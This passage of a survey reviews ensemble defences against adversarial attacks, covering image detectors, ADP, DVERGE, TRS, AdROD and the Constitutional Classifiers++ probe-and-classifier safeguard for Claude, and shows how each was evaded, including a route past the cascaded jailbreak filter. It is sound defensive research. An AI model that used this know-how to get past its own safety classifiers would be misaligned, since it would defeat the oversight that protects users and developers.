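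The detectors differed, especially Gong's and Metzen's, each of which caught about half of the examples that had fooled the other. Feinman's added much less, catching just 4% of the examples made against Gong's. He et al. call Feinman's detector the weakest of the three, which would explain why examples made against it rarely fool the other two, while examples made against them nearly always fool it.

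Using three different detectors raised the perturbation needed by an attacker who knew about all of them from 0.11 to 0.18 at most. The experiment doesn't include the perturbation needed to beat each detector alone, so some of the increase may come from just one of them. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues say that evading the group takes only slightly more distortion than evading its strongest detector.

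The table only partly supports their suggestion that transfer explains the group's weakness. If transfer were the main cause, detectors that often caught each other's examples should have been much harder to beat together. A joint attack doesn't need transfer, because it lowers whichever detector's output is highest and then moves on to the next.

### What a rise in cost is worth

A defender could argue that any extra difficulty for the attacker is useful, for instance if it makes the attack more visible. On CIFAR-10, the change that beat the three detectors averages less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an image file, and He and colleagues describe it as imperceptible, so the rise of about 60% doesn't help a person notice the attack. On MNIST, the change averages 17% of the full range per pixel, which would probably show as smudges on a black-and-white digit, although people could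 very likely still read it. He and colleagues call this change "very small" but don't report asking anyone to look for it.

Attacking every model at once also takes computing time. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case for this in *ATHENA*. They trained many classifiers on pictures altered in different ways, such as rotation, shifting or compression, and combined their answers. With full knowledge of the system, they attacked a majority vote of 22 such classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They picked one classifier at a time, added a single-step perturbation against it and checked which others were also fooled. They stopped when enough classifiers were fooled or the perturbation reached a size limit.

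| Size limit, relative to the length of the picture | Attacks that fooled the vote | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4% | under 2 seconds |
| 0.275 | 71.8% | 34 seconds |

With 72 classifiers on MNIST, the strongest attack took about ten minutes per picture, about 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network. Meng and colleagues add that the changes were large enough for a person to notice, and that a detector caught 89.8% of the attacked digits.

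Part of the added effort and distortion comes from their choice to perturb each picture for one classifier after another instead of using a summed loss. When Meng and colleagues optimised against the average of all the classifiers the attacker knew about, the attacks succeeded more often as that number grew, without larger perturbations, although they took longer to compute. The detector also faced an attacker who did not try to evade it, and it was an adapted version of Feinman's, the one that He and colleagues found weakest.

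Needing 34 seconds per picture is a real obstacle for an attacker who wants a million attacked pictures, but it hardly matters to one who needs a single picture to pass. The defense also takes computing time, because the defender has to run 22 classifiers on every clean picture that arrives, while the attacker needs computing time only for attacks.

The case for combining models is stronger when attackers have no copy of them. Meng and colleagues ran an attack that sees only the system's final labels and searches for the smallest perturbation within a limited number of queries. With the same number of queries, the perturbations needed to fool the combined system were larger than those for the single network by between 0.35 and 15.45 times. This helps protect a service that keeps its models secret and limits queries. The benefit was modest against transferred attacks. At a perturbation size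 of 0.05, a version with 12 classifiers reduced their success rate from 72.24% to 60.24%.

### Later large comparisons

Several groups have since built platforms that run many attacks against many defences. The results depend heavily on what each group counts as an adaptive attack.

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues released in 2019, generated attacks on undefended networks and then tested the defences against them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects that this tests only whether attacks transfer, although DEEPSEC's designers describe the attacker as having full access to the models. The objection applies to both single and combined defences, so the platform's results are little evidence of how a combination would fare against attackers who target it.

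DEEPSEC also averaged each defence's performance over all the attacks. If a system always stops one attack and never stops another, its average is 50%, but an attacker will use the one that works. Carlini also found that some of DEEPSEC's attacks were faulty. FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time on an MNIST network in DEEPSEC's tests, and 66% of the time when Carlini rewrote it. In another test, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.6 did worse than one limited to 0.2, which should be impossible because the first attacker can make every change the second can.

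In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) judged detectors by their worst case instead of their average. They attacked each picture in several ways and counted it as caught only if the detector flagged every version that fooled the main network. Four of the attacks each tried to maximise a different quantity. Three pushed the confidence vector away from the right answer or from its original values. The fourth targeted Gini impurity, making the scores as even as possible and so moving the picture to where the network was least certain.

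The table gives AUROC scores on CIFAR-10 for PGD attacks measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. AUROC measures how well a detector separates attacked pictures from clean ones, and 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Fisher-Rao | Gini impurity | All four must be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
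| Feinman's | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 50.9 |

The two detectors fail in different ways. Feature squeezing does well against three of the attacks and badly against Gini impurity, so one attack that its designers hadn't considered accounts for the whole drop. The combined score is slightly above the Gini score because it includes pictures on which only the other attacks fooled the network. Feinman's detector scores about 70 or more against each attack alone but does no better than guessing when it must catch all four, so it must miss different attacks on different pictures. An attacker who tries several methods and keeps the one that works would benefit from these misses even without knowing how the detector works.

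Granese and colleagues assumed that the attackers knew nothing about the detector, and left the fully informed attacker for future work. Their scores are therefore closer to a best case than a worst case for the defender.

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested 12 security classifiers, including three ensembles, with 15 attacks and 8 defences. Its five datasets cover network intrusion, malware and spam, and the attacks could change only features a real attacker could alter. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the network intrusion data. HopSkipJump needs only the model's final labels, and ZOO estimates gradients from its scores.

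| Attack | Single neural networks | Ensemble of neural networks | Single tree models | Ensemble of trees | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.48–99.48 | 98.45 | – | – | – |
| Iterated FGSM | 97.28–98.48 | 57.89 | – | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.67–97.67 | 67.23 | – | – | – |
| HopSkipJump | 68.35–78.45 | 65.61 | 97.67–99.74 | 99.74 | 96.64 |
| ZOO | 2.32–3.32 | 39.20 | 13.69–99.74 | 50.85 | 49.75 |

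FGSM succeeds 98.45% of the time against the ensemble of neural networks, about as often as against a single network. An attacker can choose that attack, so an average over the first three rows would overstate how much combining the networks helps. The low figure for iterated FGSM is suspicious, because several small steps should work at least as well as one large step. The attack may have stalled, as the first attacks on Deep Neural Rejection did. Trees have no gradients, but this didn't protect the tree or mixed ensembles from HopSkipJump. ZOO worked much better on the ensemble of neural networks than on any of the single ones.

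Zhang and colleagues also report that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against the ensembles on every dataset they tested. They use "adaptive" in an unusual sense, to describe an attacker who mixes the perturbations from several standard attacks, or from attacks on several substitute models, and adjusts the proportions to suit the target. On the intrusion data, the best mixture of four attacks succeeded 99.5% of the time. This attacker responds to the defence's behaviour but doesn't follow gradients through the whole system, so a joint attack may succeed more often where gradients are available.

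### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Researchers now generally expect a defence to face adaptive attacks before anyone calls it robust. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner proposed testing a detector first with a strong attack by someone unaware of it. If that attack fails, the tester writes a new loss that covers both the classifier and the detector and attacks again. Carlini and Wagner reason that if an attacker with full knowledge fails, attackers who know less will fail too.

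That reasoning holds only for the best possible attack with full knowledge. SFAD missed far more of the PGD pictures transferred from substitute networks than of those made on its main network, so a standard attack on the main network was clearly not the best use of the attacker's knowledge. An adaptive attacker could also have made the pictures on a substitute.

In 2019, Carlini and others published a checklist for such tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as using adaptive and varied attacks and checking that each has converged, meaning that more steps no longer improve it. The 2026 paper uses AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings. Three follow gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes the picture at random and keeps the changes that work. Fixed settings make results comparable and prevent careless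 tuning, but they also mean that the attacks aren't adapted to the defence. Someone testing a stack would still have to write a loss that accounts for rejection.

Adaptive attacks also need checking. A 2024 attack was reported to reduce the robustness of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence to near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that its perturbations had exceeded the 8/255 limit by a factor of up to 20. Attacks that kept to the limit still fooled the defence on some images but left it with significant robustness. People also saw the wrong class in many of the images that fooled the defence, so its answers there were arguably not mistakes.

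Evaluations in 2026 still vary in how much the attacker knows about the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats the safeguards around a language model as an ensemble of learned detectors. It tests them against attackers who know the defence they face, except for one defence, which it names, that was too expensive to attack this way. It also attacks each safeguard by optimising the quantity that safeguard computes, which is a harder test than any of the original evaluations. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* ranks an ensemble trained on attacked records as its strongest defence, but tests it only with transferred attacks. The ranking may be right for attackers who have only a substitute model, but it doesn't show how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who had a copy of it.

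## Making models fail on different inputs

When models are trained separately and then combined, they differ only by chance, and attacks aimed at the whole group have usually overcome those differences. Defenders have therefore tried to make the models differ more. Some train the networks together, with a loss that rewards differences between them. Others give each model a different input, such as another model's internal activity or a scrambled copy of the image.

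### Different scores for the wrong classes

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known training method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). ADP trains every network to give the true class its highest score, but encourages the networks to differ in how they divide the remainder among the wrong classes. It does not reward networks for making different mistakes on clean pictures, because accurate networks make few mistakes and adding more would reduce accuracy.

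To measure this, they delete the true class's score from each network's confidence vector and rescale the remaining scores to a vector of length 1. The diversity D is the squared volume that these vectors span. With two networks, D is simply 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two vectors, so it is 0 if the networks favour the same wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they favour entirely different ones. The training loss is

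(sum of the networks' classification losses) − α · (entropy of the averaged confidence vector) − β · log D

Entropy is high when the scores are spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the networks could minimise the loss by giving the true class a score of 1, which would leave nothing to divide among the wrong classes.

They used α = 2 and β = 0.5 with three networks. For ten classes, their formula for the ideal result gives the following scores for a picture of a dog. The grouping of the wrong classes is an invented example and can change from one picture to the next.

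| Network | Dog | Cat, deer, horse | Bird, frog, aeroplane | Car, ship, truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.14 each | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.59 | 0 | 0.14 each | 0 |
| C | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 each |

A perturbation that pushes network A from "dog" to its runner-up, "cat", should be less likely to fool B and C, which give "cat" no score. The weakness is that the loss directly controls only the scores on clean pictures, not how a perturbation changes them.

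The first results looked very good. The table gives accuracy for three networks trained in the ordinary way, with the entropy term alone, and with the full loss.

| Test | Ordinary | Entropy only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 50.7% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

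On CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from the entropy term, which makes the averaged prediction less confident but does not explicitly reward diversity. Pang and colleagues observe that this term also lets the networks differ, and that they became more diverse even without the D term. Still, the D term, which explicitly rewards diversity, added only 5 of the 25 percentage points gained at ε = 0.01.

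The method made training take about 10% longer. The ensemble was slightly more accurate on clean pictures, although each network alone was slightly less accurate. The gains under attack were much smaller on CIFAR-100, where the remaining probability is split among 99 wrong classes. With PGD at ε = 0.005, accuracy rose only from 26.6% to 32.1%.

### What better attacks left of it

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including ADP, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They noticed that the PGD attack in ADP's original evaluation took only ten steps of ε/10 each, so it could move a pixel by at most ε in total. A pixel that started at a random value on one side of its original value therefore couldn't reach the opposite edge of the permitted range. This may partly explain why PGD did slightly worse than a similar attack that starts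 from the clean picture.

They also doubted that ADP would withstand attacks better than networks trained on attacked pictures, although one comparison in the original paper suggested it did. That comparison was less clear than they implied. At ε = 0.02, ADP was ahead, 31.0% to 27.8%, under the attack that starts from the clean picture, but behind, 30.4% to 32.8%, under PGD.

Their re-evaluation used the trained networks that Pang's group had released, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity ε of 0.01, which limits the change in any pixel value to less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. Each row below adds a change to the attack in the previous row.

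| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The other attack, by Brendel and Bethge, starts from a heavily changed picture that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It was needed only for the last few pictures, because larger steps, more steps and repeated attempts had already cut accuracy from 48.4% to 7%. The 48.4% figure therefore mostly reflected how early the original attack had stopped. Unlike Deep Neural Rejection, ADP has no component that would obviously hide the gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work.

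They broke two other ensembles in the same study. In one, each network learned a different way of splitting the classes into two groups, and the system chose the class whose pattern best matched the networks' answers. Its reported accuracy of 57% at ε = 0.031 fell to below 5% after they removed some numerically unstable calculations that had disrupted earlier attacks. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, even though it attacked the plain average of the three confidence vectors instead of the vote. Giving the networks different tasks or numerical formats had not made them hard to fool together.

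These attackers had full access to the networks, while ADP's stated purpose was to reduce transfer. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) therefore tested ADP against attackers without that access, on the grounds that black-box attacks should be ineffective if ADP does reduce transfer. It used an adaptive black-box attack that the original evaluation had not included. Later measurements suggest that ADP leaves most of the transfer between its own networks in place. At ε = 0.03, between 60% and 70% of the attacks on one network also fooled another.

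### Gradients and fragile features

That measurement comes from *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which compared ADP with two methods that act more directly on what the attacker uses. Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises networks whose gradients point in similar directions. It needs a modified activation function because the usual one produces zero gradients too often for the penalty to work well. GAL did not reliably stop transfer either. In an ensemble of three networks, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of them.

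DVERGE tries to make the networks rely on different fragile features, the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues held responsible for adversarial examples. Suppose the ensemble has networks A, B and C, and the training set includes a truck and a dog. Training then goes as follows:

1. Change the truck picture slightly, so that one of A's inner layers responds to it as it does to the dog. A person still sees a truck, but A will probably answer "dog".
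2. Train B and C to label the changed picture "truck".
3. Do the same with pictures made for B and for C, each time training the other two networks.

DVERGE first trains the networks on clean pictures, and it changes the choice of inner layer at random during training. Each network's loss originally included an ordinary classification term, but in practice DVERGE drops that term and trains only on the changed pictures, as *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) also describes. These pictures remain close enough to the originals to teach the ordinary task too.

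In DVERGE, no network trains on attacks against itself, so network A can keep the fragile features that such attacks exploit, provided networks B and C learn not to depend on the same ones. DVERGE therefore loses less accuracy on clean inputs than training each network to resist attacks against itself, although it takes about as much computation.

DVERGE substantially reduced transfer between networks. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that all three networks labelled correctly and attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03. Only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network fooled another. This is close to what the diversity argument requires for a stack when the attacker knows only one of its members. However, Yang and colleagues did not use the strongest transfer attacks, which have raised low transfer rates between other networks.

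The *TRS* method combines two penalties. One is the absolute value of the cosine between two networks' gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal. The other is

the largest value, over all pictures within a small distance of the original, of (length of the first network's gradient + length of the second's)

Penalising long gradients makes the networks less sensitive and tends to make them smoother. TRS uses PGD to search for the worst nearby picture, because a network can have a short gradient at the original picture and a long one just beside it. Its training therefore resembles training on attacked pictures, but it penalises sensitivity instead of wrong answers.

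*TRS* tested all these methods with 50-step PGD, giving the attacker full access. The figures are accuracies. AdaBoost, an older way of building ensembles, is not designed to resist attacks.

| Ensemble | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 1.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 4.5% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 4.1% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
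| Orthogonal gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Orthogonal, and short at the original picture | 73.4% | 30.2% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 69.2% | 28.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 93.0% | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

ADP's 9.0% at ε = 0.01 is close to the 10% that Tramèr's group had reached with single runs of PGD. Orthogonal gradients alone failed on CIFAR-10, as they had on MNIST. Adding a penalty on sensitivity helped a great deal, and extending it to nearby images helped more. The TRS paper reports that both of its penalties contribute, but these figures suggest that much of TRS's strength comes from making each network harder to fool, as the linear formula for three robust copies of one model would predict.

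TRS kept 82.8% accuracy on MNIST against the stronger APGD attack at ε = 0.15. But EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that favours changing few pixels, reduced TRS's accuracy to 23.3% at one setting and 1.4% at a more aggressive one. EAD has no fixed limit on the perturbation, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for PGD.

No method came close to solving the problem on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of 0.02, the largest in the table, fooled TRS on 85% of images, even though the usual limit is higher, at 8/255 (about 0.031).

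DVERGE's results illustrate the difference between transfer and joint vulnerability. At ε = 0.03, attacks on one network rarely fooled the others. In another test, where the attacker had full access to the ensemble, a smaller perturbation of 0.02 fooled it on almost 90% of images. The networks had different weaknesses, but an attacker who could see all of them could exploit those weaknesses together. Some of these attacks may have fooled the ensemble's averaged output without fooling every network, which would leave a disagreement that a second stage could detect. The published accuracies don't show how often that happened.

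Yang and colleagues describe DVERGE's robustness to attackers with full access as "still quite low", and say the method depends on adversarial training for protection against them. Combining the two gave higher accuracy than adversarial training alone on clean pictures and transferred attacks, but lower accuracy when an attacker with full access used larger perturbations. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network has limited capacity, and that learning varied fragile features leaves less of it for features that resist attack.

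### A probe and a text classifier

All these ensembles consist of similar networks that receive the same picture. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined two very different detectors to protect Claude, the language model of their employer, Anthropic. The attacks are jailbreaks, messages worded to make a model give out information that its safeguards should withhold, in this case about weapons. Jailbreaks have no perturbation size, since the attacker may write anything.

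One detector is a separate, smaller language model, which reads the conversation as text and judges whether it is harmful. The other is a probe, a linear classifier that reads the activations inside the protected model while it is writing its answer. Both are binary detectors, and the system combines them with a weighted average of their logits:

combined score = α · (probe's score) + (1 − α) · (text classifier's score)

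The probe scores every token (a word or part of one) and averages the scores over a run of about 16 tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm. Its training labels apply to whole conversations, although the harmful part may come late. The training loss therefore gives most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm are highest, and doesn't penalize it for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. The averaging and the weighting both reduced the number of successful attacks, as did reading every layer of the protected model instead of a few.

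Cunningham and colleagues compared the detectors on about 7,000 conversations by people whom Anthropic had invited to attack its safeguards. No conversations by these people had been used in training. Each detector and combination had a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations from a public collection.

The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did nearly as well as the text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a text classifier a third of that size. Averaging the probe with the larger text classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The paper shows these other rates only in charts, without exact figures.

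The charts also show how similarly the detectors ranked the attacks, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two detectors put all the conversations in the same order. The probe and the larger text classifier had a lower correlation than the two text classifiers did. This was a better test of diversity than one on clean data, because the detectors were ranking real attacks. But the lower correlation may not have caused the improvement. The probe was also more accurate than the smaller text classifier, so one would expect it to work better in combination with the larger one even if its ranking had been no more different.

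The weight α was chosen on the same conversations used to measure success, which slightly favours all the combinations. This probably matters little, since equal weights were close to the best choice for the probe and the larger text classifier.

In one sense the probe has no extra information, because the protected model computes its activations from the text. The same is true of the later layers in Deep Neural Rejection. The detectors differ in how they process the text. The benefit plausibly arises because a jailbreak must remain intelligible to the protected model to work, so wording that confuses a small text classifier may still leave clear signs of its meaning inside the larger model.

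To save computation, the finished system runs the text classifier only when the probe's score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of conversations. It then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier. In a month of real use, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. It needed about an eighth of the computation of an earlier system that used two text classifiers in the same way. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation in total.

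Running the text classifier only on conversations the probe flags saves computation, but it weakens the protection that using two different detectors could offer. An attacker who keeps the probe's score below its threshold has to fool only the probe, because the text classifier never runs. The threshold is strict, though, since the probe flags about a hundred times as many conversations as the system refuses.

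Anthropic also paid people rewards of up to $35,000 for attacking the complete system. The attackers could adapt to its responses but could not see its weights or use its gradients. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, an attack that produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

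That is good evidence that the system is hard to break by hand, but only weak evidence that the probe made the difference. The earlier system, which used two text classifiers, had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, one would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one could easily be chance. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude.

### Detectors that change with every frame

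*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses varied object detectors to protect self-driving cars. These are ordinary recognition models that draw a labelled box around each object in a camera picture, and they do not look for attacks. The attacker sticks a printed patch on or near an object, such as a stop sign, to stop the car from recognising it.

AdROD starts with one trained object detector and produces ten variants of it for each camera frame. A small generator network turns random numbers into adjustments to the detector's weights. Training uses only clean pictures, and the loss penalises correlations between the variants' weights. Each variant also receives its own scrambled copy of the frame. AdROD divides the frame into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the pixels within each block, in an order set by the same random numbers. Each variant learns to detect objects in pictures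 scrambled in its own way, but the scrambling distorts an adversarial patch designed for the normal picture.

Wu and colleagues tested the two kinds of variation separately, using a patch designed to hide stop signs from the original detector. In this test, the system accepted an object if any variant found it. Clean accuracy is mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, expressed as a percentage.

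| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Original detector with scrambled pictures | 83.4% | 13.2% |
| Ten variants, no diversity | 70.5% | 56.2% |
| Varied weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Varied scrambling only | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

Varying the input reduced the attack's success by 21 percentage points, more than twice as much as varying the weights. Doing both reduced it by 51 points, more than the sum of the separate reductions. Scrambling the input without retraining made the results worse, so distorting the patch was not enough by itself.

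Accepting every object that any variant reports also brings in many false ones, which is why clean accuracy fell to 42.4%. AdROD reduces this problem by measuring how much the ten variants' scores for the presence of an object vary at each position in the frame. Scores tend to vary more for an attacked object than for a false one, because the patch hides the attacked object from only some variants. The system keeps all confident detections, but keeps an uncertain one only if it is among the ten whose scores vary most. It then adds the original detector's results. Clean accuracy recovers to 54.1%, and the attack still succeeds only 19.5% of the time.

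SFAD and Deep Neural Rejection reject images with suspicious scores. That isn't an option in a moving car, so AdROD treats the object as present when there is disagreement.

The protection extended to other objects and patches. Across ten combinations, attacks that fooled the original detector 37.5% to 91.3% of the time fooled AdROD 8.8% to 28.8% of the time. An object detector trained on attacked stop signs did slightly better than AdROD on stop signs, but attacks on people and cars still fooled it 50% to 68% of the time. In tests at one site, a printed patch on a real stop sign fooled AdROD an average of 2.5% of the time. Two such patches filmed from a vehicle in a security challenge fooled it an average of 21.9% and 31.0% of the time.

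Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence, including the generator, but not the random numbers in use. Such an attacker can generate their own variants and design a patch that keeps all of them from detecting the sign. The best of these attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who knew only the original detector.

That is a small increase, but some other results suggest that the attacks could have been stronger. When the attacker had every component and designed the patch on ten variants, success fell to 16.9%, even though extra knowledge should not make an attack worse. Adding a term to reduce the variants' disagreement also lowered the success rate. The designers conclude that fooling so many detectors at once makes it harder to find a patch, and they may well be right. But stopping the search too early, as the first tests of ADP did, could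 produce the same results, so 25.7% is best read as a lower limit on what an informed attacker can achieve.

Running ten variants on every frame takes about 13 times as long as running the original detector, and it reduced the rate on a car's computer to 5.4 frames a second. A second version of AdROD therefore runs only the original detector until an object it has been tracking disappears abruptly for three frames. This version adds about 3% to the running time in normal use and is about five times slower under attack. It was slightly easier to fool, and it can't help with an object the original detector never found.

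### Comparing the two approaches

| Method | What differs | What stays the same | Best-informed attacker tested | Effect on clean inputs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | scores for wrong classes | network design, training data, input | full access | slightly more accurate | about 10% more training time |
| DVERGE | fragile features | network design, training data, input | full access | small loss | about as much training as adversarial training |
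| TRS | gradient directions, with less sensitivity | training data, input | full access | small loss | a PGD search during training |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | type of model and what it reads | source of training data, conversation | people using the live system | refuses 0.05% of requests | about 1% in use |
| AdROD | weights and order of pixels | original detector, training data | everything except the random numbers | accuracy from 56.2% to 54.1% | 13 times slower, or 3% when idle |

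An ensemble of three networks built with the training methods takes about three times as much computation to run as one network. The probe avoids most of this extra computation because it reuses activations that the protected model has already computed.

The systems that vary what each model reads have better published results, but their attackers had less access. ADP also looked strong until someone with full access attacked it properly. Feature squeezing, which also used several versions of each picture, failed once someone attacked it as a whole. Unlike feature squeezing, AdROD trains a separate variant for each version of the picture and keeps changing them in a way the attacker can't predict. Some of its strength may therefore come from secrecy rather than diversity.

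AdROD's test of each component is the closest to a fair comparison, because it kept the patch, the original detector and the rule for combining results the same. The results favour varying the input over varying the weights, but the patch was made for the original detector alone. The comparison between the probe and the text classifiers has a similar limit, because its attacks came from a fixed collection and were not designed to fool that pair. To learn whether the probe and text classifier would resist a joint attack better than DVERGE's networks did, someone would have to let an attacker with access to both optimise against the combined score.

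## Training the second stage on attacked inputs

Differences in how base classifiers respond to an attack are useful only if the second stage can interpret them. Clean training data produces too little disagreement for the second stage to learn much about it. Several groups have therefore attacked the base classifiers and trained the second stage on the resulting outputs.

### A detector that learns from mismatches

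In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. They trained two networks separately on the same task, joined their confidence vectors and passed the resulting twenty numbers to a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. This second stage classifies a picture as clean or attacked, but does not identify what the picture shows.

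Each dataset had two networks of similar accuracy but different design, chosen so that a gradient attack on one would affect the other differently. For MNIST, these were a small convolutional network (97.57% accurate) and a fully connected one (96.62%). For CIFAR-10, they were VGG16 (92.50%) and ResNet-50 (92.04%).

The training data came from 10,000 pictures, each randomly either attacked or left unchanged. For each attacked picture, one of the two networks was picked at random, and the distortion was increased until that network made a mistake. This was repeated for seven kinds of distortion. Four use gradients: FGSM, an iterated FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, which changes the pixels that most affect the output. The other three are blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

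When trained and tested on the same kind of distortion, the detector classified 91% to 98% of pictures correctly. The table lists the share of attacked pictures the detector caught, next to the published rates for feature squeezing.

| Attack | Two networks, MNIST | Two networks, CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.0% | 93.0% | 20.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 92.0% | 94.0% | 55.0% |
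| JSMA | 93.0% | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| DeepFool | 91.0% | 91.0% | 77.4% |

All the attacks targeted one of the two networks and ignored the second stage, so they represent an attacker unaware of the detector. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the smallest perturbation that works is also the hardest to detect. A detector that looks for mismatches between the networks probably finds such perturbations easiest to detect, because they are the least likely to transfer, though the claim may hold for a detector that examines pixels. The iterated FGSM images from CIFAR-10 differed from the originals by a root-mean-square of only about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255. A somewhat larger change might have fooled both networks and removed the mismatch.

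The clean pictures also made the task easier because they came from the training part of each dataset. The networks had probably learned from most of them and would agree on nearly all. On new CIFAR-10 pictures, the two networks have error rates of 7.5% and 8.0%, so they could disagree on up to 15.5%. A second stage that has learned to treat a mismatch as an attack would flag many of those. The cross-validation used the same training pictures, so it can't measure how many new clean pictures would be flagged.

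### Attacks left out of training

Monteiro and colleagues then trained the second stage on one kind of distortion and tested it on the others. Accuracy on unseen attacks still exceeded 90% in some cases. JSMA was the best attack to train on for MNIST, and DeepFool for CIFAR-10. Detectors trained on blur or noise did much worse on other attacks, although training on salt-and-pepper noise worked surprisingly well against DeepFool and JSMA.

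This is encouraging, but the unseen attacks were fairly similar to the seen ones. All seven stopped as soon as they caused a mistake, so they tended to leave the same pattern in the scores: one network was barely on the wrong side of its boundary, and the other was often still right. The made-up example below shows how a second stage trained on that pattern might respond to other attacks on a picture of class 1.

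| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | clean |
| Barely fools network 1 | (0.47, 0.51, 0.02) | (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | attacked |
| Fools network 1 completely | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | uncertain, probably attacked |
| Fools both | (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | (0.04, 0.95, 0.01) | clean |

More training could settle the third row but not the fourth, whose scores look just like those of a clean picture of class 2.

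Another drawback of training on attacks is that the second stage learns what disagreement means for those attacks, and it can mean something else for others. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) measured this in a network intrusion detector with six base classifiers, including decision trees, linear models and a neural network. Its second stage uses learned weights to add up three signals: the uncertainty of the combined prediction, the disagreement between the six classifiers, and an anomaly score for how far the traffic lies from harmless traffic. The table shows the best weights for each attack and how well the weighted sum separated attacked from clean records.

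| Attack | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Anomaly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.743 |
| PGD (L-infinity) | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.759 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.748 |
| Random noise on every feature | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.896 |
| Fixed shift of every feature | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.988 |

Disagreement was the most useful signal for the gradient attacks and almost useless for the fixed shift. Using a single set of weights for all attacks gave an average AUROC of 0.579, not much better than chance. AMDS therefore uses the anomaly score to predict an attack's family, then applies weights learned for that family. Olukola and Rahimi report that this raised the average to 0.942. They leave open how the system would handle a family it was not trained on. On a second dataset, it was no more accurate than a plain vote (52.7% against 52.9%).

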